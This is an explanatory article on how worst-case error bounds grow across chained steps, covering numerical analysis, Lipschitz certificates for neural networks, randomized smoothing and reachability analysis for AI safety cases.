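# How Worst-Case Error Bounds Grow in Safety Arguments with Many Steps

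## How errors combine when one step feeds the next

An error bound guarantees that the difference between what a system produces and what it should produce stays below a stated number. Engineers can seldom prove such a guarantee for a complicated system all at once, so they divide the system, or the argument about it, into steps, bound the error of each step, and combine the results into a bound on the whole. If the steps can enlarge the errors they receive, the combined bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, and after a few dozen steps it may not rule out any outcome. Numerical analysts have worked on this problem since the 1940s, because a computer rounds the result of most operations and uses the rounded number in the next. In AI safety, neural networks, long plans and debates between AI systems have the same chained structure.

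Bounds of this kind can serve as evidence in a larger document called a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of an online UK Ministry of Defence manual, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A hospital's safety case for a chatbot might claim that the chatbot will not reveal patient records, and support the claim with the design of a filter and the results of ten thousand hostile test questions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They object that safety cases for AI mostly defend a finished model at release, whereas older industries build the case from first design to decommissioning. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute,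 expects safety cases for AI to mix experiments with conceptual and mathematical arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" for the company's training runs.

### The vocabulary of a bound

Suppose a surveyor measures a corridor by laying a metre rule end to end fifty times, and each placement can be off by up to a millimetre. The per-step error, written ε (epsilon), is the largest error that a single step adds by itself, here one millimetre. The total is off by at most 50 millimetres. This is a worst-case bound because it holds for every input and every pattern of errors that the assumptions allow, including the unlikely one in which all fifty placements err in the same direction. A bound of ten metres would also be true, but it is loose, meaning that it is far above the largest error that can occur. A vacuous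 bound, such as "the probability of failure is at most 1", is true but rules nothing out.

A one-millimetre error at the surveyor's third placement is still one millimetre at the fiftieth. In other processes, a step can enlarge or shrink the error it receives. The sensitivity of a step is how much its output can change for a given change in its input. For example, if a step squares a number between 0 and 1, moving the input from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by only 0.01, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 changes the output by 0.19. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the smallest number such that two outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between their inputs. For the squaring step L is 2, and the ratio of output change to input change approaches 2 only when both inputs are near 1. Any larger number, such as 5, is a Lipschitz bound that is correct but looser than necessary.

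### The recurrence and its three regimes

Let e(k) be the largest possible gap, after k steps, between the value that the chain produces and the correct value. The next step starts from the wrong value. It can stretch the existing gap to at most L·e(k), and it then adds a fresh error of at most ε:

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

A chain that starts with no error has e(1) ≤ ε, then e(2) ≤ ε(1 + L), then e(3) ≤ ε(1 + L + L²). The bracket is a geometric series, and summing it gives, for any L other than 1,

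e(n) ≤ ε(L^n − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1 the sum is simply nε, as with the metre rule. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.001.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Step at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 | 49 |
| 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.170 | 241 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 | never |

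When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, and the earliest errors account for most of it. In a 50-step chain with L = 1.1, an error from step 1 is multiplied by about 107 over the next 49 steps, and the first ten steps contribute 62 per cent of the final bound. At L = 1 the growth is linear and every error contributes equally.

A step with L below 1 is called a contraction because it shrinks the errors it receives. If every step has the same L below 1, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the chain is. With L = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this ceiling is 0.01. Once the error reaches 0.01, each step removes a tenth of it, which is 0.001, and adds 0.001 of new error, so the total stays the same.

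The standard textbook case is Euler's method, which follows the solution of a differential equation by taking short straight steps of length h. An early error may grow or shrink by the end, as the University of British Columbia (UBC) teaching page *Error Analysis of the Euler Method* points out, so the errors of the steps can't simply be added up. UBC's *Global truncation error* derives a recurrence in which each step multiplies the existing error by at most 1 + Bh and adds a new error of at most Ah²/2, where A and B are constants that depend on the equation. If the end time is fixed, halving h roughly halves the total error, because there are twice as many steps but each adds a quarter as much error and magnifies the existing error less. If h is fixed and the calculation runs further into the future, the bound grows exponentially.

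### How many steps before the bound becomes vacuous

Suppose the outputs of a chain always lie between 0 and 1. No error can then exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. Setting the formula equal to 1 and solving for n gives the length at which this happens:

n = ln(1 + (L − 1)/ε) / ln L

If each step multiplies the error it receives by at most L = 1.1 and adds at most ε = 0.001, the bound is still informative at step 48 but vacuous from step 49. Cutting ε tenfold delays that point to step 73, and another tenfold cut delays it to step 97. Each cut adds about 24 steps, roughly ln 10/ln 1.1, because the permitted length depends on ε only through a logarithm. At L = 2, a tenfold cut adds between three and four steps. At L = 1, it multiplies the permitted length by ten, from 1,000 steps to 10,000.

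Reducing the sensitivity L usually helps more than reducing ε. Lowering L from 1.1 to 1.05, with ε left at 0.001, moves the limit from step 49 to step 81, which is further than a tenfold reduction in ε would move it. Lowering L to 1.01 moves the limit to step 241.

### Adding up probabilities

Many safety arguments concern the probability that a step fails altogether, so in them ε is a probability. Under the union bound, the counterpart of the metre rule, the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' separate failure probabilities. If each of 50 steps fails with probability at most 0.001, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.05. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

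The union bound is useful because it needs no assumption about how the failures are related. If they never occur together, the total is exactly the sum. If they always occur together, the true figure for the fifty steps is 0.001, and the union bound is fifty times too high. Independent failures fall in between, at 1 − 0.999^50, or about 0.049. For small totals, assuming independence improves very little on the union bound. The difference matters in long chains. Over 1,000 steps, independent failures give about 0.63, while the union bound gives 1.

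If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to calculate that the chance of success falls to s after ln s/ln p steps. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at step 69; at 99.9 per cent, it does so at step 693. In this model, a tenfold cut in the error rate allows a task about ten times as long, because nothing magnifies an earlier mistake.

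### Does the error grow, or only the bound?

The recurrence uses only two facts about each step, L and ε. Those facts alone cannot justify a smaller bound, because a system whose steps each multiply their input by L and always err upward by ε reaches the bound exactly. Most real systems have other properties that the recurrence ignores. A vacuous bound therefore leaves open whether the real error also grows this way and whether a better proof could avoid the growth.

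An error bound that uses only an equation's Lipschitz constant can be accurate for one equation and far too large for another. In y′ = y, a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size, and in x′ = −x it decays at that rate. Both right-hand sides have Lipschitz constant 1, so a proof that uses only this constant must allow errors to grow by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time in both. This is correct for y′ = y, where two solutions that start slightly apart separate at that rate. A rounding error acts like a slightly different starting point, which is why Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Accumulation of errors* treats the separation of neighbouring solutions as essentially the smallest a worst-case estimate can be. For x′ = −x, the solutions converge. After ten units of time, the proof allows an error to have grown 22,000-fold, but the error has actually shrunk by that factor. *Existence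 of globally attracting solutions for one-dimensional viscous Burgers equation* (2014) uses this equation to motivate a finer measure, the logarithmic norm, which can show that errors shrink because, unlike the Lipschitz constant, it can be negative.

*Rounding error analysis of linear recurrences using generating series* (Mezzarobba, 2020) gives another example of a bound that grows too fast because the signs of errors are discarded. A program computes a sequence in which each term is twice the last term minus the one before it, and every arithmetic operation may be off by up to u. To be safe, the quick analysis replaces "twice the last error minus the one before" with "twice the last error plus the one before", which gives a bound of 3^(n+1)·u. But the two errors come largely from the same earlier rounding errors, so they mostly cancel. Mezzarobba follows each rounding error separately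 to the end and obtains a bound of (n+1)(n+2)·u for the same program under the same assumptions. At n = 50, the quick bound is about 2 × 10^24 times u, and the careful one is 2,652 times u. The exponential growth comes entirely from the quick analysis, though the errors allowed here can still add up to (n+1)²·u.

The simple formula can err in either direction. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that if a language model gets each token (a word or part of one) wrong with probability e, the chance that a text of n tokens is correct falls as (1 − e)^n. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that the formula is tight if the errors are independent and loose otherwise, and cites evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a text. Sinha and colleagues found that error rates can rise instead. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn,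 and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even for the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. The larger the share of mistakes the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the worse the models did at turn 100.

That is a real kind of compounding that a constant ε does not capture. However, the planted mistakes did not affect models that reasoned at length before answering. The effect also matters more for some tasks than for others. If a single mistake ruins the result, only the error rate after a flawless record matters, and that rate rose only because the record was longer, not because of the planted mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, therefore treats independent compounding only as a useful null model. The evidence it collects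 suggests that runs either go well or derail completely.

### When no better proof will help

Some methods can reach their exponential worst-case bound. Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve n linear equations in n unknowns, removes one unknown at a time by subtracting multiples of one row of numbers from the others. The common version, partial pivoting, first moves the row with the largest entry in the current column to the top, so the multiple is never larger than 1. An entry can then at most double at each step, and after n − 1 steps it can be 2^(n−1) times as large as the largest entry in the original table. Rounding errors grow with it. The numerical analyst James Wilkinson found a table that reaches this limit exactly (Shah and Urschel, 2026, *Entry growth in Gaussian elimination*), so no proof can lower the bound.

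Yet this is the standard solver in Matlab, Julia and Python. Spielman and Yu (2026) write in *Large Growth Happens* that, by the worst-case analysis, ordinary 16-digit arithmetic is provably sufficient only up to about 50 unknowns, but users almost never see large growth in practice. Part of the gap can be explained by assuming that the matrix entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. John Urschel proved in *On the Growth Factor of Random Matrices* (2026) that the growth is then very likely to stay close to the square root of the number of unknowns. For 1,000 unknowns, that is on the order of 30, compared with a worst case of 2^999.

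The guarantee now covers only typical inputs. Spielman and Yu show that even for random entries, large growth is more likely than specialists had conjectured, though still too rare to justify abandoning the method. Real problems are also not random draws, and Shah and Urschel cite two families of equations from applied mathematics in which exponential growth occurred.

Treating errors as random can also tighten bounds that grow only linearly. When a computer multiplies two lists of n numbers pairwise and adds the products, the worst-case rounding bound grows like n. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, the bound grows like the square root of n, which matches observed errors far better, according to *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026). In 16-bit arithmetic, where one rounding can be off by 1 part in 2,048, the worst-case formula stops giving a bound when the lists reach 2,048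 numbers. At that length, the probabilistic formula still limits the error to about 14 per cent of the sum of the products' absolute values, with a probability above 99.99 per cent. That probability is not guaranteed if the errors share a direction.

The alternative is to change the method and keep the worst-case guarantee. Complete pivoting is slower because it searches the whole remaining table for its largest entry, but its worst-case growth is far below exponential, although Shah and Urschel proved that it is still faster than every fixed power of n. Partial pivoting that chooses the row at random, with larger entries more likely, still has nearly exponential growth for some inputs. For simple addition, changing the method takes little extra work. When a program adds a million numbers one after another, the earliest can go through almost a million roundings. If it adds them in pairs,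 then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, each number goes through only 20, and the worst-case bound grows with the logarithm of the number of terms, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

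## Certifying a neural network by multiplying the sensitivity of its layers

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which works on the previous layer's output. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers mislabel photographs by altering them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. A small input change chosen to cause a mistake is called an adversarial perturbation. Developers can train a network on examples of such changes, but a new attack may still succeed. Researchers therefore also look for certificates, which are proofs that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer to a given input.

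This is the case of the recurrence e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε in which ε is zero. The only error is the attacker's change to the input, and a certificate has to bound how much the layers can magnify it.

*LiST* (2026) explains that attacks and certificates give upper and lower limits on a network's robustness. An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack is an upper limit on the share for which it is robust. The share that certificates cover is a lower limit. If the network classifies 70 of 100 images correctly under attack and certificates cover 45, it is robust on between 45 and 70 of them.

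### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and less for every other label. Its answer is the label with the highest score, so an attacker has to close the gap of 3. Let L be a Lipschitz bound for the whole list of scores, with distances measured in the usual Euclidean way, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An input change of size r then moves the list of scores by at most L·r. The gap closes fastest if the top score falls and the second score rises by equal amounts, in which case it shrinks by √2·L·r. The answer therefore cannot change for any perturbation smaller than

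R = (s₁ − s₂)/(√2·L)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two highest scores. R is the certified radius. If L is 1, the photograph has a certified radius of about 2.1. With only two labels, a network can use a single score whose sign gives the answer, and the radius is the size of that score divided by L. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, extend this to many labels by comparing the top label with each rival and taking the smallest radius.

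A Lipschitz bound L means little without the gap between the top two scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides both L and the gap by 1,000, so the certified radius does not change.

Researchers usually put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and a common test radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. Each colour photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 values. An attacker who changes 1,296 of these values by one brightness level out of 255 reaches the limit of this radius. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees usually produces a change far larger than the radius. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

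### The product of the spectral norms

A simple layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds some constants, and applies an activation function to each number. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The constants cancel when two inputs are compared, and ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so only the matrix can magnify the difference between the inputs. The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

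If the first layer magnifies a difference by at most ‖W₁‖ and the second by at most ‖W₂‖, the two together magnify it by at most ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the general rule that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. For a network f with n layers this gives

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖x − x′‖

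The bound is global, meaning it holds for every pair of inputs, and it requires only one norm per layer, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers. Twenty layers of norm 2 give a bound of 2²⁰, or about a million. For the photograph with a gap of 3, the certified radius is then about two millionths. Changing one pixel by one brightness level is a far larger change than that, so the certificate is true but covers no change that an ordinary image file could store.

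Small inaccuracies in each layer's constant compound in the same way. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work gave the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the correct value is 1/4. In a network with 20 sigmoid layers, that correction lowers the product by a factor of 4²⁰, about a trillion.

### Why the product is loose

Consider two layers with no activation function, each mapping two numbers to two numbers. The first layer multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Their matrices are diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10). Each has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But together the layers return every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row have a product bound of 10²⁰, while the true constant is still 1.

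The bound is loose here because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first layer stretches most. If the second layer were a copy of the first, both would stretch the same direction and the true constant would be exactly 100. The two networks have the same norms, so no formula that uses only the norms can give the true constant for both. A better bound needs information about how the layers interact, which can come from the matrices or, in proofs based on interpretability, from an understanding of what the network computes.

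Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018) observed in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* that each added layer can introduce another mismatch of this kind. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call the product of the layers' sensitivities "very pessimistic" and meaningless for networks with many layers.

The activation functions are a second source of looseness. At any given input, each ReLU neuron is either on, in which case it passes its number along, or off, in which case it outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons the network is linear, and its sensitivity is the norm of

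Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … D₁ W₁

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The product bound ignores the D matrices altogether, although an off neuron blocks whatever error reaches it.

### Tighter bounds and what they cost

One could try every on/off pattern and take the largest norm, but a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10³⁰ for only 100 neurons. Even this search would give only an upper bound, because some patterns may not occur for any real input. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

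Their alternative, SeqLip, treats two neighbouring layers at a time. It breaks each layer's weight matrix into rotations and a list of stretching factors, and splits the stretching evenly between the pairs that layer belongs to. For each pair, it finds the on/off pattern of the neurons in between that gives the largest magnification, then multiplies the results across pairs. The bound is lower than the plain product when the directions one layer stretches do not line up with those the next layer stretches. For the layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), with a ReLU between them, SeqLip gives exactly 1.

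The search is much shorter because it no longer covers combinations of patterns across layers. For ten layers of 20 neurons, it covers about 10 million patterns instead of 10⁶⁰. A layer with hundreds of neurons still has too many patterns to search, so Virmaux and Scaman approximate the maximum there. If the approximation falls below the true maximum, the result is no longer a guaranteed bound. In their tests, SeqLip improved on the simpler bound by up to a factor of 8. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the results remained extremely large, and the tests did not show whether the true constant was also large.

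Other methods use longer runs of layers. A bound by Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet averages over all the ways of cutting the chain into runs, multiplying the matrices within each run before taking norms. For the diagonal pair there are two ways, with values 1 and 100, so the bound is 50.5. Pintore and Després replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply all the matrices, and then take the norm. This gives 1 for the diagonal pair and takes little computation, but it works only for certain ways of measuring distance, such as the largest change to any single pixel. It also discards the signs of the weights, so it misses cancellations between positive and negative terms. The same weakness made the bound from the quick rounding analysis in Mezzarobba's example grow exponentially.

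LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), analyzes all the layers at once. When the input to a ReLU neuron changes, its output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. LipSDP writes this as a quadratic inequality for each neuron, connects the inequalities through the weight matrices, and finds the smallest Lipschitz bound it can prove from them. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem solvable in polynomial time. For the diagonal pair, LipSDP again gives a bound of 1.

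According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds of any method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but has severe difficulty with the deep and wide networks used in practice. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use the fact that each layer connects directly only to its neighbours to split the one large constraint into many smaller ones without losing accuracy. Methods in this family still scale much worse than the product of norms.

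A local bound covers only the inputs near the one in question, so it can be smaller than a global bound. The squaring function has a Lipschitz constant of 2 on the range from 0 to 1, but only 0.4 on the range from 0 to 0.2. In a ReLU network, some neurons stay off throughout a small region, and one can delete them from the matrices before computing the norms. Proving that they stay off takes a separate calculation, for example with interval bounds. The certificate holds only inside the region, so the certified radius cannot extend beyond it, and every new input requires repeating the work.

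### A transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴

A recent example of the gap between product bounds and practice comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues kept a Lipschitz bound on transformers throughout training.

An ordinary transformer has no finite global bound on its sensitivity. Its attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in a text, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its sensitivity, like that of the squaring function, grows without limit as its inputs grow. The researchers rescaled attention so that its sensitivity is at most 1 when its inputs have size at most 1, and removed the usual normalization layers. Ordinary residual connections add a block's output to its input. If the block has Lipschitz constant 1,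 the sum can have constant 2, so the bound can double at every layer. The researchers replaced the sum with a weighted average, because averaging two functions of constant 1 gives a function of constant at most 1. After every training step, they also reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen cap.

They first bound the size of the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, and then track the Lipschitz bound from block to block. If a block has bound B and its output has weight α in the average, it multiplies the overall bound by 1 + α(B − 1). If B = 1 for every block, the overall bound does not grow, whatever the depth. With weight norms capped at 16, the two matrices in a feed-forward block (the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately) allow B to be about 227. For attention, B also depends on the bound on activation size, which grows from layer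 to layer too.

The main experiment used 145-million-parameter models and text from the internet. Accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text.

| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 (three methods of capping) | 10¹⁰⁵ to 10¹³⁴ | 34.8% to 36.5% | 71 to 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
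| No cap, standard design | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Holding the bound at 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half compared with the standard model. Matching that model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. With that bound, even a gap of 100 between the top two scores would give a certified radius below 10⁻²⁶². A small bound need not reduce accuracy this much on smaller tasks. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60 per cent accuracy with a bound below 2. Its prediction error was lower than that of a larger published model, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the larger model may not have been carefully tuned.

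The bound of 10²⁶⁴ appears to be very loose. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation was larger than 160, so the enormous growth that the worst-case calculation allows did not happen. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case.

The size of a model's activations does not show how sensitive it is, so the standard model's large activations do not prove that it is more sensitive. The function sin(1000x), for example, stays between −1 and 1 but has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. The batch also consisted of ordinary text, whereas an attacker would look for unusual inputs. Estimating real sensitivity requires changing the inputs and measuring how much the outputs move. The largest ratio of output change to input change found this way is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

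Newhouse and colleagues ran an attack of this kind on two small image classifiers. Both labelled about 45 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. Across 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept its accuracy under larger perturbations. This is some evidence that networks with lower bounds are actually less sensitive, although the two were also trained with different optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights.

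The bound is also harder to use for language models, because it concerns small movements of the vectors that represent tokens, while users change a text by replacing whole tokens. In these models, replacing a token can move its vector by up to 2, so even a sensitivity bound of 10 allows the output to move by 20. A certificate for small movements may therefore not cover a change to a single word.

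### Networks whose layers cannot stretch

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product is at most 1 at any depth. Cranko and colleagues called this the natural solution in 2018. This condition isn't enough on its own, because a layer can satisfy it by shrinking all distances. If each of 20 layers shrinks distances by a tenth, two inputs that start at distance 1 end up 0.12 apart. The gap between the top two scores also shrinks, which reduces the certified radius.

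Current designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. No direction is stretched or shrunk, so the problem with diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) cannot arise. Hu and colleagues use such matrices throughout LipNeXt, an image classifier with up to 2 billion parameters. LipNeXt replaces ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, with a function that takes the absolute value of some numbers and leaves the others unchanged. It combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting part of the data by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only operations of their kind that preserve all distances within a single channel of an image when the edges wrap around.

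Training normally pushes a matrix away from being orthogonal. Earlier designs corrected this with heavy computation, which kept most of those networks small. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by a small rotation to keep it orthogonal. Each update takes at most five extra matrix multiplications, and the accumulated rounding error is corrected once per pass through the training data.

With this design, adding layers no longer makes the certificate useless. Hu and colleagues tested networks of fixed width but varying depth on 400 labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both labels correctly and certifies at the stated radius. At radius 1, it rose from 22.4 per cent with 8 layers to 26.9 per cent with 64, and was 26.8 per cent with 128. For comparison, 128 layers of norm 2 would have a product bound of about 3 ×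 10³⁸.

The remaining drawback is lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters labels 85.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly. It certifies 73.2 per cent at radius 36/255 and 43.3 per cent at radius 108/255. Adding artificially generated training images and doubling the model's size raises these figures to 92.7, 81.7 and 55.8 per cent.

On the full ImageNet benchmark, the 2-billion-parameter version correctly classifies 57.0 per cent of unaltered images and certifies 41.2 per cent at radius 36/255, only half a point more than an earlier network with 86 million parameters that was also trained on generated images. When Hu and colleagues trained for radius 1 instead, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 41.0 per cent and certified accuracy to 22.4 per cent. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2 per cent at that radius. In a colour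 image of 224 by 224 pixels, radius 1 is enough to change 65,025 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level each, or to take one value from its minimum to its maximum.

### Certifying the whole network with random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the layers altogether. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and answers with the label that wins the vote. The noise for each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, the certified radius is

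R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. A slightly sharper version of the formula also uses the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the underlying theorem in 2019, and Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) state it in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*.

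An attacker who moves the input by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes cannot change. In the worst case, the probability of the winning label falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The score Φ⁻¹(p) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network, regardless of its number of layers. With σ = 0.5, this bound is 2.

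Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit, which puts a ceiling on the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.9993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.6. Ten times as many copies raise the ceiling only to 1.9. The ceiling also rises in proportion to σ, but more noise makes the images harder to recognize.

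Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this trade-off on ImageNet in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. They removed much of the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network usually used to generate images, and then applied a standard classifier. They also tested a version in which a second smoothed network chooses the noise level for each image. Hedayatnia and colleagues noticed that the diffusion model sometimes misjudges the noise and returns a distorted image, so they trained the classifier on distortions chosen to be especially misleading. The table compares these results with LipNeXt's.

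| Method, on ImageNet | Unaltered images | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% | – |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 (Sun and colleagues) | 56.0% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | 74.0% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Training on misleading distortions (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% or 68% | 64% | 40% |

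In the last row, the model with 79 per cent certifies 64 per cent of images at radius 1, and the model with 68 per cent certifies 40 per cent at radius 2. These figures come from only 100 images, so the 64 per cent could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The comparison with LipNeXt is also uneven, because the smoothing results start from large pretrained models. Still, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt at radius 1.

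In exchange, smoothing takes much more computation. LipNeXt needs one run of the network for a certificate, while smoothing typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 runs, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). On one high-end consumer graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify a single CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies, and 23 seconds when a second network chose the noise level. An answer without a certificate takes far fewer copies, about 100 in their setup.

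Smoothing also gives a weaker kind of guarantee. LipNeXt's certificate is a worst-case bound, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. A smoothing certificate can be wrong if the sample is misleading, which has a probability of at most 0.001 per image in these experiments. By the union bound, the chance of at least one wrong certificate among 100 images is at most 0.1. Sun and colleagues allow each of the two networks in their method a failure probability of 0.0005, so by the same bound the total is at most 0.001. The certified radius of the combination is the smaller of the two networks' radii, so adding the second network does not multiply any sensitivities.

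The theorem holds for every network, but a network trained only on clean images will often change its answer when noise is added, which makes p low and the radius small or zero. Developers therefore have to train the network on noisy images, which can reduce its accuracy on clean ones, or put a denoiser in front of it.

Lin and colleagues try to avoid the special training and the many runs. They run the network once, treat its response to noise as approximately linear near the input, and draw the random samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. They justify the certificates theoretically, but the certificates depend on how well the approximation matches the network's real response to noise, whereas ordinary smoothing does not need this approximation.

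## Tracking a set of possible states through layers and time

When a neural network steers a vehicle, each command changes the vehicle's position and speed, which become the network's next input. A safety proof must therefore show that the vehicle cannot reach any unsafe state, which takes more than certifying a single answer, such as the label of a photograph. Simulation tests one starting state at a time, and there are infinitely many, so reachability analysis follows the whole set of possible states at once.

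Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a cruise control in which a small network sets a car's acceleration ten times a second. The car ahead starts to brake. At that moment the cars are between 79 and 100 metres apart, and the controlled car is travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. For the next five seconds it must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel behind, which is about 52 metres at the initial speed. The proof has to cover 50 control steps, and each step repeats the same four operations:

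1. Enclose the possible states in a simple shape, for example a range for each position, speed and acceleration.
2. Push the shape through the network to find every command that it might give.
3. Push the states and commands through the equations of motion for a tenth of a second.
4. Enclose the result in a simple shape again and compare it with the unsafe states.

Each enclosure contains every state that the car can reach. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the car is safe for those 50 steps. If one does, we don't know whether the car is safe, because the unsafe state may be one that the car cannot reach. In this case, four tools proved that the car is safe, the slowest in 3.2 seconds.

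### The wrapping effect

The next step processes the extra states in an enclosure along with the real ones, so the excess can grow at each step. For example, suppose the possible states form an upright square with sides of length 1, and each step rotates them by 45 degrees around the square's centre. After one step, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2, or about 1.41, wide. The next step rotates this whole box, so the new enclosure is √2 times as wide again. After 20 steps, the enclosure is (√2)²⁰ = 1,024 wide. The true set is still a square with sides of length 1, and it returns to its original position after every eighth step.

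The growth comes from the corners of the box. In the tilted square, a point at the far right has to be at middle height. A box gives a range for each coordinate but no relation between them, so it also includes points that are both far right and high up. The next turn carries these points outwards. A rotation has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ordinary distance, but the bound grows as if the constant were √2. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. According to *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022), it is an even bigger problem with a neural network in the loop.

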